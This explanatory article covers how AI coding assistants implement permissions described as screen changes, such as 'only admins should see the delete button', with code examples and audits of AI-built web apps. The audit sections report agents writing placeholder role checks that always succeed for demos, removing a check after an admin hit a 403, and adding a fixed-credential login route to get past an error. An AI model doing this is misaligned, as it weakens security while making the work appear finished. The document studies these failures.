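# "Only admins should see the delete button": how AI coding assistants implement permissions described as interface changes

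## What hiding a button does, and where a permission is enforced

AI coding assistants write or edit program code from instructions in ordinary language. Their users often describe an application, including its permissions, by what appears on its screen, as in "only admins should see the delete button". An interface-phrased permission request like this one states who may do something by saying who should see or be able to use a screen element. An assistant can satisfy the wording by hiding the button from non-administrators. If it does nothing else, those users can still delete things, because the button is only one way to request a deletion.

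### Browser, server, endpoint and database

Part of a web application runs in the browser, on the user's own computer or phone, where it draws the page and reacts to clicks. Another part runs on a server, a computer controlled by whoever operates the application. The server usually keeps lasting records in a database.

When a user clicks a button to change a record, the code in the browser sends the server a request, which is a short message with a method (GET to read something, DELETE to delete it), an address and sometimes further data. An endpoint is an address on the server that accepts such a request and acts on it. The server replies with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, 401 means the sender has not logged in, and 403 means the sender is not allowed to do this.

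The last two codes correspond to two separate checks, authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who the user is, usually by a password at login and afterwards by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to each later request. Authorization decides whether that user may perform a given action on a given object. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for developers from a non-profit that publishes security advice, warns against confusing the two, because a logged-in user often lacks permission for much of what the system can do. Conversely, some pages, such as the login page, must be open to people who have not logged in.

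*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding permission flaws in source code, represents authorization as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which holds when user *u* may act on resource *r*. Each application has its own version of this relation. In one of the paper's examples, the server returns an invoice to any logged-in user who supplies its number. This is a leak if each invoice belongs to one account, but it is correct if invoices are shared documents. A programmer who reads only that code can't tell which case it is.

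### The delete button in code

Take a company that keeps a list of its projects in a web application. Some of the staff are admins and the rest are ordinary members. Everyone may read the list, and only admins are supposed to delete a project. The browser's part, written here with the React library, might look like this:

```jsx
function ProjectList({ projects, user }) {
  async function remove(id) {
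    await fetch(`/api/projects/${id}`, { method: "DELETE" });
  }
  return (
    <ul>
      {projects.map((p) => (
        <li key={p.id}>
          {p.name}
          {user.role === "admin" && (
            <button onClick={() => remove(p.id)}>Delete</button>
          )}
        </li>
      ))}
    </ul>
  );
}
```

The line with `user.role === "admin"` is the whole of the permission on this side. For an admin the browser draws a button next to each project, and for a member it draws only the name. On the server, an endpoint carries out the deletion:

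```js
app.delete("/api/projects/:id", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  await db.projects.delete(req.params.id);
  res.status(204).end();
});
```

Here the function `requireLogin` runs first and only handles authentication. It reads the cookie, loads the matching user's record from the database into `req.user`, and returns 401 if there is no such user.

Suppose that Maya, an ordinary member, wants to delete project 42.

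1. She logs in and opens the list. The server sends her browser the component above and the data for the projects. Her role is "member", so no delete button appears.
2. She opens the developer tools that come with every desktop browser. The component's code is there to read, including the address `/api/projects/` and the method DELETE. The project's number is in the data that her browser has already received.
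3. In the console, a box for typing commands, she enters `fetch("/api/projects/42", { method: "DELETE" })`. The browser sends the request and attaches her cookie as usual.
4. On the server, `requireLogin` finds a valid session belonging to Maya and lets the request through.
5. The next line deletes project 42, and the server replies 204.

Maya used her own account to send a message that the server accepts from anyone with a login. She could also have changed her role to "admin" in the browser's copy of the data, which would have made the button appear and work. The app has client-side-only authorization, meaning that the permission exists only in code that runs in the user's browser or app. Greying out the button or removing a page from the menu gives no more protection than hiding the button. Replacing 42 with a long random identifier would not help either, because Maya's browser needs the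 identifiers to draw the list. OWASP also advises against relying on hard-to-guess identifiers.

### Adding the server-side check

A server-side check is code or a database rule, outside the user's control, that refuses an unauthorized request. In this example it takes three lines:

```js
app.delete("/api/projects/:id", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  if (req.user.role !== "admin") {
    return res.status(403).json({ error: "Only admins can delete projects" });
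  }
  await db.projects.delete(req.params.id);
  res.status(204).end();
});
```

Maya now sends the same request. Her cookie is valid, so `requireLogin` passes the request on as before. The new condition then checks whether her role in the database is "admin". It is "member", so the server replies 403 and doesn't delete project 42. Changing the role in her browser doesn't help, because the server never reads that copy.

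*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), another paper on detecting these flaws, lists four conditions a check must meet to protect a stored object. The check must apply to the authenticated caller, cover the object that the request touches, end the request when it fails, and be strong enough for the operation. It must also run before the access on every path through the code.

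The new endpoint meets the first condition because `req.user` comes from the session. If the programmer had written `req.body.role` instead, the server would have checked a value that Maya supplied herself. The `return` ends the request; without it, the server would send the 403 and then delete the project anyway. A check that Maya may *read* project 42 would be too weak, because she would pass it and could then delete the project.

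The condition about the object is the most likely to cause trouble later. The code above checks the caller's role but not the project, which is fine while only one company uses the application. If a second company signs up, an admin of the first can delete the second's projects. To prevent this, the check has to load the project and compare its company with the caller's. Similarly, if only a project's owner may delete it, the check has to compare the owner with the caller. Security researchers distinguish function-level gaps, where an endpoint is open to the wrong role, from object-level gaps, where users with the right role can reach the wrong records. Maya's first request exploited a function-level gap.

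A permission check can also look correct but never refuse anyone. Yang and colleagues found such a check in an open-source business-intelligence platform, where it was meant to control who could delete personal access tokens (credentials that let automated programs log in). The server used a standard permission library to check whether the caller could delete the token. But in the data it passed to the library, it always listed the caller as the token's owner, regardless of who owned it, so the check always succeeded. Any logged-in user who learned another user's token identifier could delete that token and stop every automated job that depended on it. When the researchers showed a language model the endpoint's code and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none.

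### Complete mediation

The general principle predates the web. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called it complete mediation, meaning that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. They concluded that the system must reliably identify who makes each request, and that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the person's authority may have changed since.

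The value `user.role` in Maya's browser is a stored result of this kind. If the company demotes an admin at noon, the page he opened at eleven still shows the delete buttons. If only the browser checks his role, he can keep deleting projects until he reloads the page, possibly without knowing he has lost the right. A check on the server looks up his current role on each request, so it rejects a deletion at 12:01 with a 403.

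Code on the user's machine can't provide complete mediation against that user, who can alter it, skip it, or send the request from another program. The server receives only the request. One that Maya types into the console can match one from an admin's click byte for byte, except for the cookie. The cookie correctly identifies Maya, so the server can look up what Maya is allowed to do.

"Every access" also covers routes that nobody had in mind when they wrote the rule. Suppose a programmer later adds an endpoint for deleting several projects at once, or one for a phone app. Each needs the same check, because the three lines in the first endpoint don't protect the others. OWASP reasons that "an attacker only needs to find one way in". It therefore recommends checks that developers can configure once for the whole application, and denying access by default so that a forgotten endpoint refuses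 requests until someone grants access.

### The official names of the flaw

Two entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, apply to the delete button. *CWE-602*, "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security", covers a server that relies on the client (the browser or app) to implement a mechanism meant to protect the server. In one of its examples, a client sends a login command and then, only if the login succeeds, a command to change the user's address. The server changes the address without confirming the login, so an attacker can remove the login step from the client and send only the second command.

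MITRE's *CWE-862*, "Missing Authorization", covers products that do not check authorization when someone tries to access a resource or perform an action. One example is a message board that verifies the user's password and then displays any private message the user requests, including other people's.

MITRE classifies CWE-602 as an error of commission, since somebody designed a protection but put it in the wrong place, and CWE-862 as an error of omission. Maya's case fits both if the programmer thought of the hidden button as the protection. If the programmer was only tidying the screen and never considered protection, CWE-862 describes the case better, but the repair is the same either way.

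OWASP also ranks "Broken Access Control" first in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). The category groups 40 CWE entries, and on average 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of them, though this figure is not specific to hidden buttons or to code from AI assistants. According to MITRE's *CWE CATEGORY* page, CWE-862 is among the 40 and CWE-602 is not. If a report files the delete button under Broken Access Control, it is therefore referring to the missing check on the server, since the condition in the browser is not a flaw in itself.

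Human programmers were making this mistake long before coding assistants existed. The 2013 OWASP list had a narrower category for it. OWASP's page on that category, *Top 10 2013-A7-Missing Function Level Access Control*, notes that anyone with network access can send an application a request. Montana State University's *Failure to Restrict URL Access*, a guidance page that uses an older name for the category, traces many such flaws to applications that hide links and buttons from unauthorized users but leave the pages behind them unprotected. GitHub's *Missing function level access control*, a page for outside researchers who report bugs to the company, likewise lists applications that "simply hide access to sensitive actions".

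### When the browser talks to the database directly

So far there has been a server program to which a developer can add three lines. Many newer applications have none. Services such as Supabase host a database (PostgreSQL, in Supabase's case) and generate a web interface to it automatically, so that code in the browser can read and change records with no endpoint of the developer's own in between. The `remove` function in the project list would then contain this:

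```js
await supabase.from("projects").delete().eq("id", id);
```

The browser sends this command with a key that identifies the application and a token that identifies the logged-in user. The key is public by design, since every visitor's browser needs it. Supabase runs the server, so the developer has no handler in which to write `if (req.user.role !== "admin")`.

The check has to go into the database, as row-level security: rules that decide which rows of a table each user may read or change. For the project list, these would be suitable rules:

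```sql
alter table projects enable row level security;

create policy "users read projects" on projects
  for select to authenticated
  using (true);

create policy "admins delete projects" on projects
  for delete to authenticated
  using (
    exists (
      select 1 from members
      where members.user_id = auth.uid()
        and members.role = 'admin'
    )
  );
```

The first statement turns on row-level security for the table, so the database denies ordinary users any operation that no policy allows. The second lets any logged-in user read the list. The third allows a deletion only if the `members` table records the caller, identified by `auth.uid()`, as an admin.

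Without these rules, Maya can type the deletion into her console much as before, provided that the table is open to logged-in users through the generated interface. With them, PostgreSQL evaluates the policy "admins delete projects" for row 42, finds no admin record for her and does not delete the row. PostgreSQL treats a row that the policy excludes as a row that the command did not match, so Maya gets an ordinary success status with zero rows deleted instead of the earlier 403. Someone testing the rule has to look in the table to see whether the project is still there.

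Row-level security restricts deletion to admins only if its policies check the caller's role. A deletion policy that reads `using (true)` for all logged-in users has the same flaw as the faulty endpoint, because it checks only that the caller has an account. The `members` table also needs its own rules. If the role is a column in that table and users may edit their own rows, for example to change a display name, Maya can make herself an admin and the database will then allow her to delete the project.

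Developers who don't want to write the rule in SQL can block deletions from the browser and perform them in a serverless function, a small program that the hosting service runs on request. The function often holds a secret key that bypasses row-level security. If it does, it must check the caller's role itself, as the endpoint above does.

### What hiding the button is good for

Hiding the button from members still helps honest users. A delete button on every project clutters the screen, and a member may click one by accident, which only produces an error message if the server-side check is in place. OWASP accepts browser checks that improve the user's experience, as long as they never decide whether someone gets access.

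MITRE recommends repeating on the server any security check that the client performs. It also lists some modest benefits of keeping the client's check, which gives users quick feedback about what the application expects, saves the server a little work, and can help detect attacks. For example, the project list gives members no way to send a deletion, so if the server refuses one from a member's account, the likely causes are a page left open since before the user was demoted, a bug in the interface, or someone writing requests by hand.

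## What "only admins should see the delete button" asks for

The sentence "only admins should see the delete button" has two main readings. On the interface reading, the application should display the button only to admins. On the capability reading, the button stands for the action it triggers, so only admins should be able to delete projects, whether through the button or by any other route. Maya's project list hides the button but leaves the endpoint unguarded, so it satisfies the interface reading but not the capability reading.

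Many other phrasings leave the same choice open, such as "grey out Delete for members", "regular users shouldn't have the admin page in their menu" or "only managers can click Approve". "Only admins can delete projects" does not, because it names the action itself.

### A test for telling the readings apart

Suppose a member deletes a project without using the button. If the person who asked for the change would say the application had violated the request, they meant the capability reading. Otherwise, the interface reading was enough.

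Most people who run a company's project list would probably say that Maya broke the rule if she deleted project 42, even if she never saw a delete button. The question is whether the rule was violated, though, not whether the outcome was unwelcome. A disk failure that destroyed project 42 would also be unwelcome, but nobody would say it broke the rule about admins.

In the reverse case, members see the button, but the server refuses with a 403 whenever they click it. Someone who also objects to this wants both the hidden button and the restriction. Most people who ask for an admin-only delete button probably want both, so the capability reading usually means adding a server-side check and still hiding the button.

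Software engineers have used a similar question to separate facts from wishes. In lecture slides for a software engineering course, Notkin (1997) took the statement that everyone on an escalator is wearing shoes and asked what happens if someone without shoes gets on. One barefoot rider proves the statement false if it is meant as a fact, but if it is a wish, the rider has broken a rule that still stands. The word "should" marks the delete-button sentence as a wish, and the test also shows whether that wish is about the screen or about the projects.

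### Six requests with nearly the same wording

The test gives different answers for requests that look alike on the page.

| Request | What happens behind the screen | Violation? | Correct implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only admins should see the delete button" | A member sends the deletion by hand | Yes | Hide the button, and have the server refuse deletions from non-admins |
| "Only HR should see the salary column" | A colleague finds the salaries in data that her browser received | Yes | Leave salaries out of everything the server sends to people outside HR |
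| "Only free users should see the upgrade banner" | A paying user finds the banner's text in the page's code | No | A condition in the browser is enough |
| "Only beta testers should see the new reports page" | Another user types the page's address | Depends on the reason for hiding it | Hide the link; add a server-side check if the page reveals or changes anything that other users should not reach |
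| "Only admins should see the delete button in the list", where members may delete their own projects from a settings menu | A member deletes a project without the list's button | No for her own project, yes for someone else's | Hide the button in the list, and have the server accept deletions from admins and from the project's owner |
| "Only admins should see the delete button", where the endpoint already refuses non-admins | A member sends the deletion by hand and gets a 403 | A deletion would be one, but the server prevents it | Change the browser code only, after confirming that the existing check works |

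With the salary column, seeing is itself the protected act, so the wording is almost exact. A browser-only implementation still fails. If the server sends complete employee records and the page merely leaves out one column, anyone can read the figures in the browser's developer tools. The server has to remove them first:

```js
app.get("/api/employees", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const employees = await db.employees.list();
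  const isHR = req.user.role === "hr";
  res.json(employees.map(({ salary, ...rest }) =>
    isHR ? { ...rest, salary } : rest
  ));
});
```

Other features can leak the same data. If the server lets any user sort the list by salary, the order shows who earns more than whom even when the figures are missing. A spreadsheet export needs the same treatment as the page. In an application without its own server program, row-level security isn't enough by itself, because its policies select rows, not columns. A policy that lets staff read their colleagues' names from the `employees` table also lets them read the rest of those rows. The usual fix is to move salaries into a separate table with a stricter policy. The request also leaves open whether employees may see their own salary.

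The upgrade banner is at the other extreme. A paying user who finds it in the page's code gains nothing and does the company no harm. But if the banner contained a discount code reserved for free users, the server would have to check who redeems it.

How strictly the unfinished reports page needs to be hidden depends on why the team wants to hide it. If the team only wants to spare people a confusing page, a user who types in the address does no harm. If the page can overwrite real data, or shows figures that the user couldn't otherwise read, the server has to refuse unauthorized requests. If the team wants to keep the feature secret until launch, even the page's code should not reach other users' browsers.

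The members who may delete their own projects show that a server-side check can also be too strict. The admin-only check from the earlier project list would stop them from using their own settings menu. The condition for refusing has to become:

```js
if (req.user.role !== "admin" && project.ownerId !== req.user.id) {
```

In the last row of the table, the speaker would still call a member's deletion a violation, but there is no server code to add. The test identifies what must be true of the finished application, and how much of that is already true depends on the existing code.

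### Why people describe permissions by the screen

People know most software only through its screen. The well-built applications they have used both hid the button and blocked the action for users without permission, so people naturally refer to the permission by mentioning the button. Someone who has never heard of an endpoint would struggle to describe the rule in terms of one.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave an influential account of how listeners get from such wording to what a speaker wants. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he introduced the term implicature for what a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers "I have to work". Alan understands that she isn't going, although she hasn't said so.

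Grice explained this by a Cooperative Principle, the assumption that people contribute what the purpose of their conversation requires. Its maxims include being relevant and giving as much information as needed but no more. His definition covers only statements, so strictly speaking it excludes a request to a coding assistant, though the encyclopedia notes that people convey things through questions and imperatives in much the same way. The same encyclopedia's *Paul Grice* describes listeners who hear a sentence phrased as a question and infer that the speaker is making a request.

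Grice also set out a general pattern for working out an implicature. Adapted to the delete button, it goes like this:

1. The speaker has said that only admins should see the delete button.
2. The speaker is presumably being cooperative, so the remark serves the shared purpose of building a usable application.
3. The remark would be puzzling if members were free to delete projects anyway. It makes sense if the speaker thinks that members must not delete them.
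4. The speaker can expect the listener to notice this and has added nothing to prevent the conclusion.
5. The speaker therefore means that only admins may delete projects.

Speakers can normally cancel a conversational implicature without contradicting themselves. "Only admins should see the delete button, but members can still delete projects from the settings menu" is a sensible instruction, while "Only admins can delete projects, but members can still delete projects from the settings menu" is a contradiction. This suggests that the interface wording implies the restriction without stating it. But Bottyan argues in a critique of Grice's criteria that cancellability alone doesn't establish an implicature. A speaker can also rule out one sense of an ambiguous word ("the bank, I mean the river bank"), and perhaps some people use "see the delete button" as an idiom for "have the right to delete".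 The server needs the same check whether the restriction is implied or part of the phrase's meaning.

Step 3 has a more serious problem. Applied to the upgrade banner, the same steps imply that paying users must not be able to upgrade any further, which nobody means. Critics of Grice call this overgeneration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pattern can usually produce implicatures that don't exist as easily as those that do. Critics also object that several different intentions would often make the same remark cooperative. For example, a speaker who wants a less cluttered list is as cooperative as one who wants to protect the projects.

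So background knowledge, rather than the maxims, distinguishes the delete button from the banner. Grice included such knowledge among the things a listener relies on. Deleting a project destroys other people's work, often permanently, and companies appoint admins partly to limit who can do that. Showing the wrong person a banner does no comparable damage. A listener who didn't know what deletion does would have no reason to prefer the capability reading.

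### What the speaker wants and what the server can do

Requirements engineering, the study of what software has to achieve and for whom, has terms for the gap between the button and the rule. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) define a requirement as a desired state of affairs in the environment, the part of the world that the software is supposed to affect. A specification describes how the machine must behave at its interface with that environment to achieve the requirement.

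Their example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. The computer that controls the turnstile can't enforce this directly because it receives no signal when a visitor enters. It does receive a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. This is enough because of two facts about the turnstile: a visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push it while it is locked. The computer can therefore keep entries from exceeding payments by locking and unlocking the barrier at the right moments.

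Jackson and Zave give three conditions that a requirement must meet to count as a specification. It may mention only events that the machine shares with its environment. It may constrain only events that the machine controls. And it must state each constraint in terms of what has already happened, since a machine has no information about future events. "Nobody enters without paying" fails the first condition because the machine can't detect an entry directly.

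Zave and Jackson's later paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), developed this into a general framework. Zave describes its message as being that the environment is the only thing that matters when it comes to requirements. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that condenses the paper's definitions, adds a term for facts like those about the turnstile. Domain knowledge consists of relevant statements about how the environment is, whatever the machine does. The relation between the three is often written

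*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that the domain knowledge *K* and the specification *S* together must be enough to prove the requirement *R*.

On the capability reading, the project list fits this scheme as follows:

- *R*: No project disappears because someone other than an admin wanted it deleted.
- *K*: The login session identifies the person at the keyboard, the roles in the database match the company's actual admins, and a project disappears only if the server deletes it.
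- *S*: When a deletion request arrives from a session whose role is not "admin", the server keeps the project and replies 403.

The server can't stop Maya from sending the request, just as the turnstile's computer can't stop a visitor from inserting a coin. But the server controls the deletion, so a programmer can implement *S*. The check doesn't help if an admin leaves his laptop unlocked and Maya uses it. The server then follows *S* exactly, but *R* still fails because part of *K* was false.

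If *S* is instead "the browser draws the button only for admins", the requirement follows only if *K* also states that people delete projects solely by clicking the button. That is easy to believe because it holds for nearly all users on nearly every day, but Maya's console command shows that it is false. The programmer has overlooked another way to delete projects, like an open gate next to the zoo's locked turnstile.

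On the interface reading, the requirement is that members see a list without delete buttons. What people see on their screens is also part of the environment, and the condition in the browser is a good specification for this requirement. Zave and Jackson's distinction therefore shows what each reading takes for granted, but not which reading a speaker intends.

It also accounts for the application whose endpoint is already guarded. A programmer who changes only the browser code can treat the server's refusal as a given and put it in *K*, and then only needs to hide the button. This works only if somebody has confirmed that the server refuses, since merely assuming the check exists proves no more than the assumption about clicking.

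### The parts of the rule that are missing

Slankas and Williams (2012), in *Extracting Database Role Based Access Control from Unconstrained Natural Language Text*, break an access rule into the three parts that most models of access control share: a subject, an action and a resource. They were addressing a problem similar to that of the delete button. Many systems enforce permissions only in the application, so anyone who gets around the application can reach the data. They wanted to put the same rules into the database as well.

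Given the sentence "A nurse can order a lab procedure for a patient", the method extracts the subject "nurse", the action "order" and the resources "lab procedure" and "patient". It then generates database commands that let the nurse role read and add rows in the two matching tables.

The same analysis gets much less from the delete-button sentence. Its subject is "admins", its action is "see" and its resource is "the delete button". The button isn't a resource in the database, and "see" would at most correspond to permission to read. The action that needs checking, "delete", appears only in the button's name, and the resource that needs protecting, "projects", doesn't appear at all. To recover the rule, a reader has to take the action from the button's label and then find out what the button acts on. Even then, the reader doesn't know whether an admin may delete every project or only those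 of their own company, or whether archiving a project counts as deleting it.

The word "only" makes the sentence precise about who may act. Slankas and Williams treat it as granting a permission to one role and withholding it from the others, but they found that its meaning depends on its position. "Only doctors write prescriptions" excludes nurses. "Doctors only write prescriptions" means that doctors do nothing else in the system, and "doctors write only prescriptions" means that they write nothing else. Their software therefore records an exclusive permission only when the word applies to the subject, as it does in "only admins".

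Documents written for developers have gaps as well. *Relation Extraction for Inferring Access Control Rules from Natural Language Artifacts* (Slankas, Xiao and colleagues, 2014) examined five documents, mostly requirements for healthcare, university course and conference software. Roughly a fifth of the access rules identified had no explicit subject, and another 11% had only "system" or "user". Roughly a fifth had a vague object such as "list" or "record", but only four rules had no object at all. The percentages can't be used to estimate how incomplete interface-phrased requests are, because these documents tended to leave out who a rule applies to, while the delete-button sentence leaves out what it applies to. They do show that professional authors also rely on readers to fill in parts of a rule.

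One of the paper's sample sentences describes a screen: "The system displays a list of enrolled students for the course." Slankas and colleagues count it as containing access rules, although it mentions only a display. The person who may read the list, a professor, appears in the sentence before it. Requirements documents were thus using descriptions of screens to express permissions well before anyone typed such descriptions into a coding assistant.

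Even trained readers don't always agree on which sentences contain access rules. Three researchers marked these sentences independently, and their agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.82 across the four documents measured, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

### When the speaker means only the display

Some people who say "see" are asking only about visibility. A designer may be working on the layout while a colleague handles the server. A small company may trust every member to delete projects but want fewer accidental clicks, so it shows the button only to admins and lets everyone else delete from the settings menu. An experienced developer may choose "see" because they know that hiding a button doesn't change who has permission to delete.

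In such cases, an added server-side check can do damage. Suppose a member of the company runs a script under her own account every night to delete old test projects. If the request was only about clutter but a programmer applies the capability reading, the script starts receiving 403s, and the company has a new policy that the speaker didn't ask for.

The surrounding conversation often helps show which reading the user intends. "The list looks cluttered, so only admins should see the delete button" suggests the interface reading, while "an intern deleted a client's project yesterday, so only admins should see the delete button" suggests the capability reading. The sentence alone doesn't settle it, and neither Grice's theory nor the studies of requirements documents measured how often people intend each reading.

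Some speakers had neither reading in mind. A person who doesn't know that a browser can send requests without a button can't have meant to forbid it. If that person hears about Maya and says the application violated the request, a sceptic could reply that this is a new request, made after the fact. The sceptic has a point about what the speaker was thinking, but people routinely hold others to instructions in situations they didn't foresee when giving them. Someone who asks a house-sitter to keep the front door locked probably hasn't thought about the back door, and would still be angry to find it open.

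## How often AI-built applications lack the server-side check

The best evidence comes from an audit of 200 public web applications that AI systems had written almost entirely. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found broken access control in 64% of them. Maya's deletion of project 42 would fall into this category, but so would many flaws unrelated to hidden buttons. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often her problem occurs in such applications than to an estimate of it.

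### An audit of 200 applications

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an assistant and reading little or none of the code. Deng and colleagues looked for applications people had built this way with Claude Code or Lovable. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a coding assistant that also runs tools and edits many files. Lovable is an online platform that turns a user's description into a working application.

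Both products leave traces in a project's files, which the researchers used to find 74,800 candidate projects on GitHub. They discarded trivial projects, oversized ones and tutorials, then kept only those in which AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code. This left 9,041 applications. The median one had about 8,250 lines of code, and its first and last commits were eight days apart. About 96% were web applications, and the researchers drew their 200 at random from the 984 of these that were online.

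Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every application twice, once with each of two packages of security instructions, and together produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Merging duplicates left 2,125. Another AI agent then traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the authors independently reviewed every remaining case and counted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 applications.

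The audit probably missed few flaws. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the audit's reports and found no flaws that the audit had missed. The audit procedure also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a test application with a maintained list of vulnerabilities.

Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 cases. Of these, 261 were in backend (server) code, 77 in frontend (browser) code, and one in a configuration file. Deng and colleagues rated 215 of the 261 backend cases as critical or high severity. One of the audited applications, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information through broken access control.

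The backend figure isn't a count of missing server-side checks. Some of the 261 endpoints may have an incomplete check, such as one that tests the caller's role but not which company owns the project. The figure may also omit some missing checks, because a reviewer could file a browser-only permission under frontend code, where the programmer put the condition, rather than under backend code, where the check is missing.

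Applications without their own server program have the same problem in their databases. Deng and colleagues cite CVE-2025-48757, a public vulnerability record about Lovable-generated sites. The sites' row-level security policies were insufficient, so attackers could reach users' data without logging in. The record's severity score is 9.3 out of 10.

All 200 applications were open source and showed almost no human authorship, so the results may not carry over to a company's private software or to projects where a programmer rewrites much of what the assistant produces. The researchers also used Claude Code to audit applications that Claude Code had built, though they tried to limit any resulting bias with a second auditing product and their own review. OWASP reports a much lower figure for the same category, but Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because the software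 and methods differ so much.

### Rules that nobody stated

Deng and colleagues also tried to work out what caused each vulnerability. Two of them read the faulty code, the commits that introduced it and any nearby comments, and described the cause in their own words. They then merged their descriptions into eight "failure modes". The table lists them, each with a hypothetical example of how it could leave the project list open to Maya.

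| Failure mode | Vulnerabilities | How it could happen in the project list |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 658 (55.5%) | The request mentions only the button, and the agent writes a deletion endpoint without a role check |
| Demo-oriented design | 174 (14.7%) | The agent writes a placeholder role check that always succeeds, so that the demonstration runs smoothly |
| Incomplete change propagation | 110 (9.3%) | The agent guards the endpoint for deleting one project but leaves an older one for deleting several |
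| Function-fix side effects | 100 (8.4%) | An admin reports an unexpected 403, and the agent removes the check |
| User-dependent security | 72 (6.1%) | The agent writes row-level security rules and leaves it to the user to apply them, which the user doesn't know |
| Forgotten obligations | 50 (4.2%) | A comment reads "TODO: check role", and nobody returns to it |
| Hallucination | 13 (1.1%) | The agent calls a permission function that doesn't exist, and the error handling lets the request through |
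| Insecure instructions | 9 (0.8%) | The user asks for the role check to run in the browser |

Hidden security rules are requirements that safe code must meet but that the user's request doesn't state. Deng and colleagues give the examples of hashing passwords before storing them and enforcing security checks on the server. They add that such rules often don't affect what the application visibly does, so a missing one may go unnoticed.

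Such a rule is a kind of unstated invariant, meaning something that must always be true for the program to be acceptable but that the request does not mention. If the owner of the project list wants only admins to delete projects but mentions only the button, the unstated invariant is that the server refuses deletions from everyone else.

The other failure modes can expose an endpoint even when somebody thought of the rule. In one audited application, the agent added a check for a new group of endpoints but left 11 older ones unprotected. In another, the agent got around a login error by adding a route that let people in with a fixed username and password.

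The figure of 658 has a weakness, though, because the researchers had the projects' files and history but not the users' conversations with the agent. They could count an insecure instruction only if it was saved in the project or mentioned in a comment, which they say is part of why such instructions look rare. The same problem affects hidden security rules. If a user typed "make sure the server checks for admins" and the agent ignored it, the finished code would look the same as if the user had never mentioned the server.

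The 658 cases also don't all concern permissions. Deng and colleagues found hidden rules most often in broken access control and in injection, where an attacker's input runs as code or as a database command. They give no figure for the overlap between hidden rules and broken access control, so it is unknown how many missing permission checks stem from a hidden rule.

### Tests with known prompts

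Researchers who write the requests themselves can compare the code with what they asked for. Tenzai, a security company, ran such a test in December 2025 with five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Replit and Devin. Each agent built a shopping site, a forum and a file server from the same prompts, for a total of 15 applications.

The researchers describe their method in the abstract of a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026), a security conference. Their prompts specified functions and technologies but included no security guidelines. The team searched the code with automated scanners, attacked the running applications with AI agents, and had people verify every finding. The abstract gives 70 vulnerabilities, while SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*, which reports Tenzai's original publication, gives 69.

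None of the 15 applications was exploitable through SQL injection or cross-site scripting, the two best-known types of injection attack. According to the abstract, agents do well at avoiding flaws that have a generic, built-in protection, such as a standard way of passing values to a database. Authorization has no equivalent, because each application has its own rules about who may do what.

The agents handled basic authorization requirements reasonably well but struggled as the rules became more complex, "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts". The prompts could include this guidance without giving security guidelines, since a rule about who may read which orders is also part of how a shop works. SecurityWeek quotes Tenzai as saying that improper authorization of access to APIs, the endpoints an application offers to other programs, was among the most common problems.

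A Japanese news report, @IT's *5大コーディングエージェントの比較で分かった「バイブコーディング」の落とし穴* (2026), describes two of these flaws. In the shop that Codex built, the server made sure that shoppers could read only their own orders, but it skipped the check for every other role, so a seller could read any order in the system. In the shop that Claude Code built, a deletion endpoint checked ownership only if the caller had logged in. @IT says that this endpoint deleted orders, whereas the code in 21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?*, a condensed account of the test, deletes products. Rewritten in JavaScript, that code has this structure:

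```js
if (req.user) {
  if (req.user.role !== "admin" && product.sellerId !== req.user.id) {
    return res.status(403).end();
  }
}
await db.products.delete(req.params.id);
```

If Maya logs in as an ordinary shopper and tries to delete a product, she gets a 403. If she logs out and sends the same request, `req.user` is empty, so the server skips the permission check and deletes the product. The agent put the rule on the server but implemented it incorrectly. Better wording about who may delete what would probably not have prevented this.

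Other results of Tenzai's test are more like the delete button case, because the agents built the requested function but left out a rule that nobody had mentioned. The prompts didn't include a rule that order quantities must be positive, and four of the five agents built shops that accepted negative quantities, so an attacker could place an order with a negative total. Three of the five built shops that let sellers list products at negative prices. Fourteen of the 15 applications had no limit on login attempts.

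The differences between products were small. @IT reports 13 vulnerabilities each for Codex, Cursor and Replit and 16 for Claude Code. Tenzai researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin that the comparison had no real winner (*Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*).

In a master's thesis from the University of Turku, *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) had GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write only the server's part of an application. One of the five tasks was role-based access control, in which a user's role determines what the user may do.

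Khan attacked the finished servers manually and found several flaws that affect permissions. One was mass assignment, in which the server copies every field that a user sends into the database. A member editing her display name could add `role: "admin"` to the same request and make herself an admin. DeepSeek's code was the most likely to build successfully but also had the most vulnerabilities, including gaps in object-level authorization. Gemini's code failed to build more often but was safer. The models weren't building an interface, so interface work can't explain these flaws.

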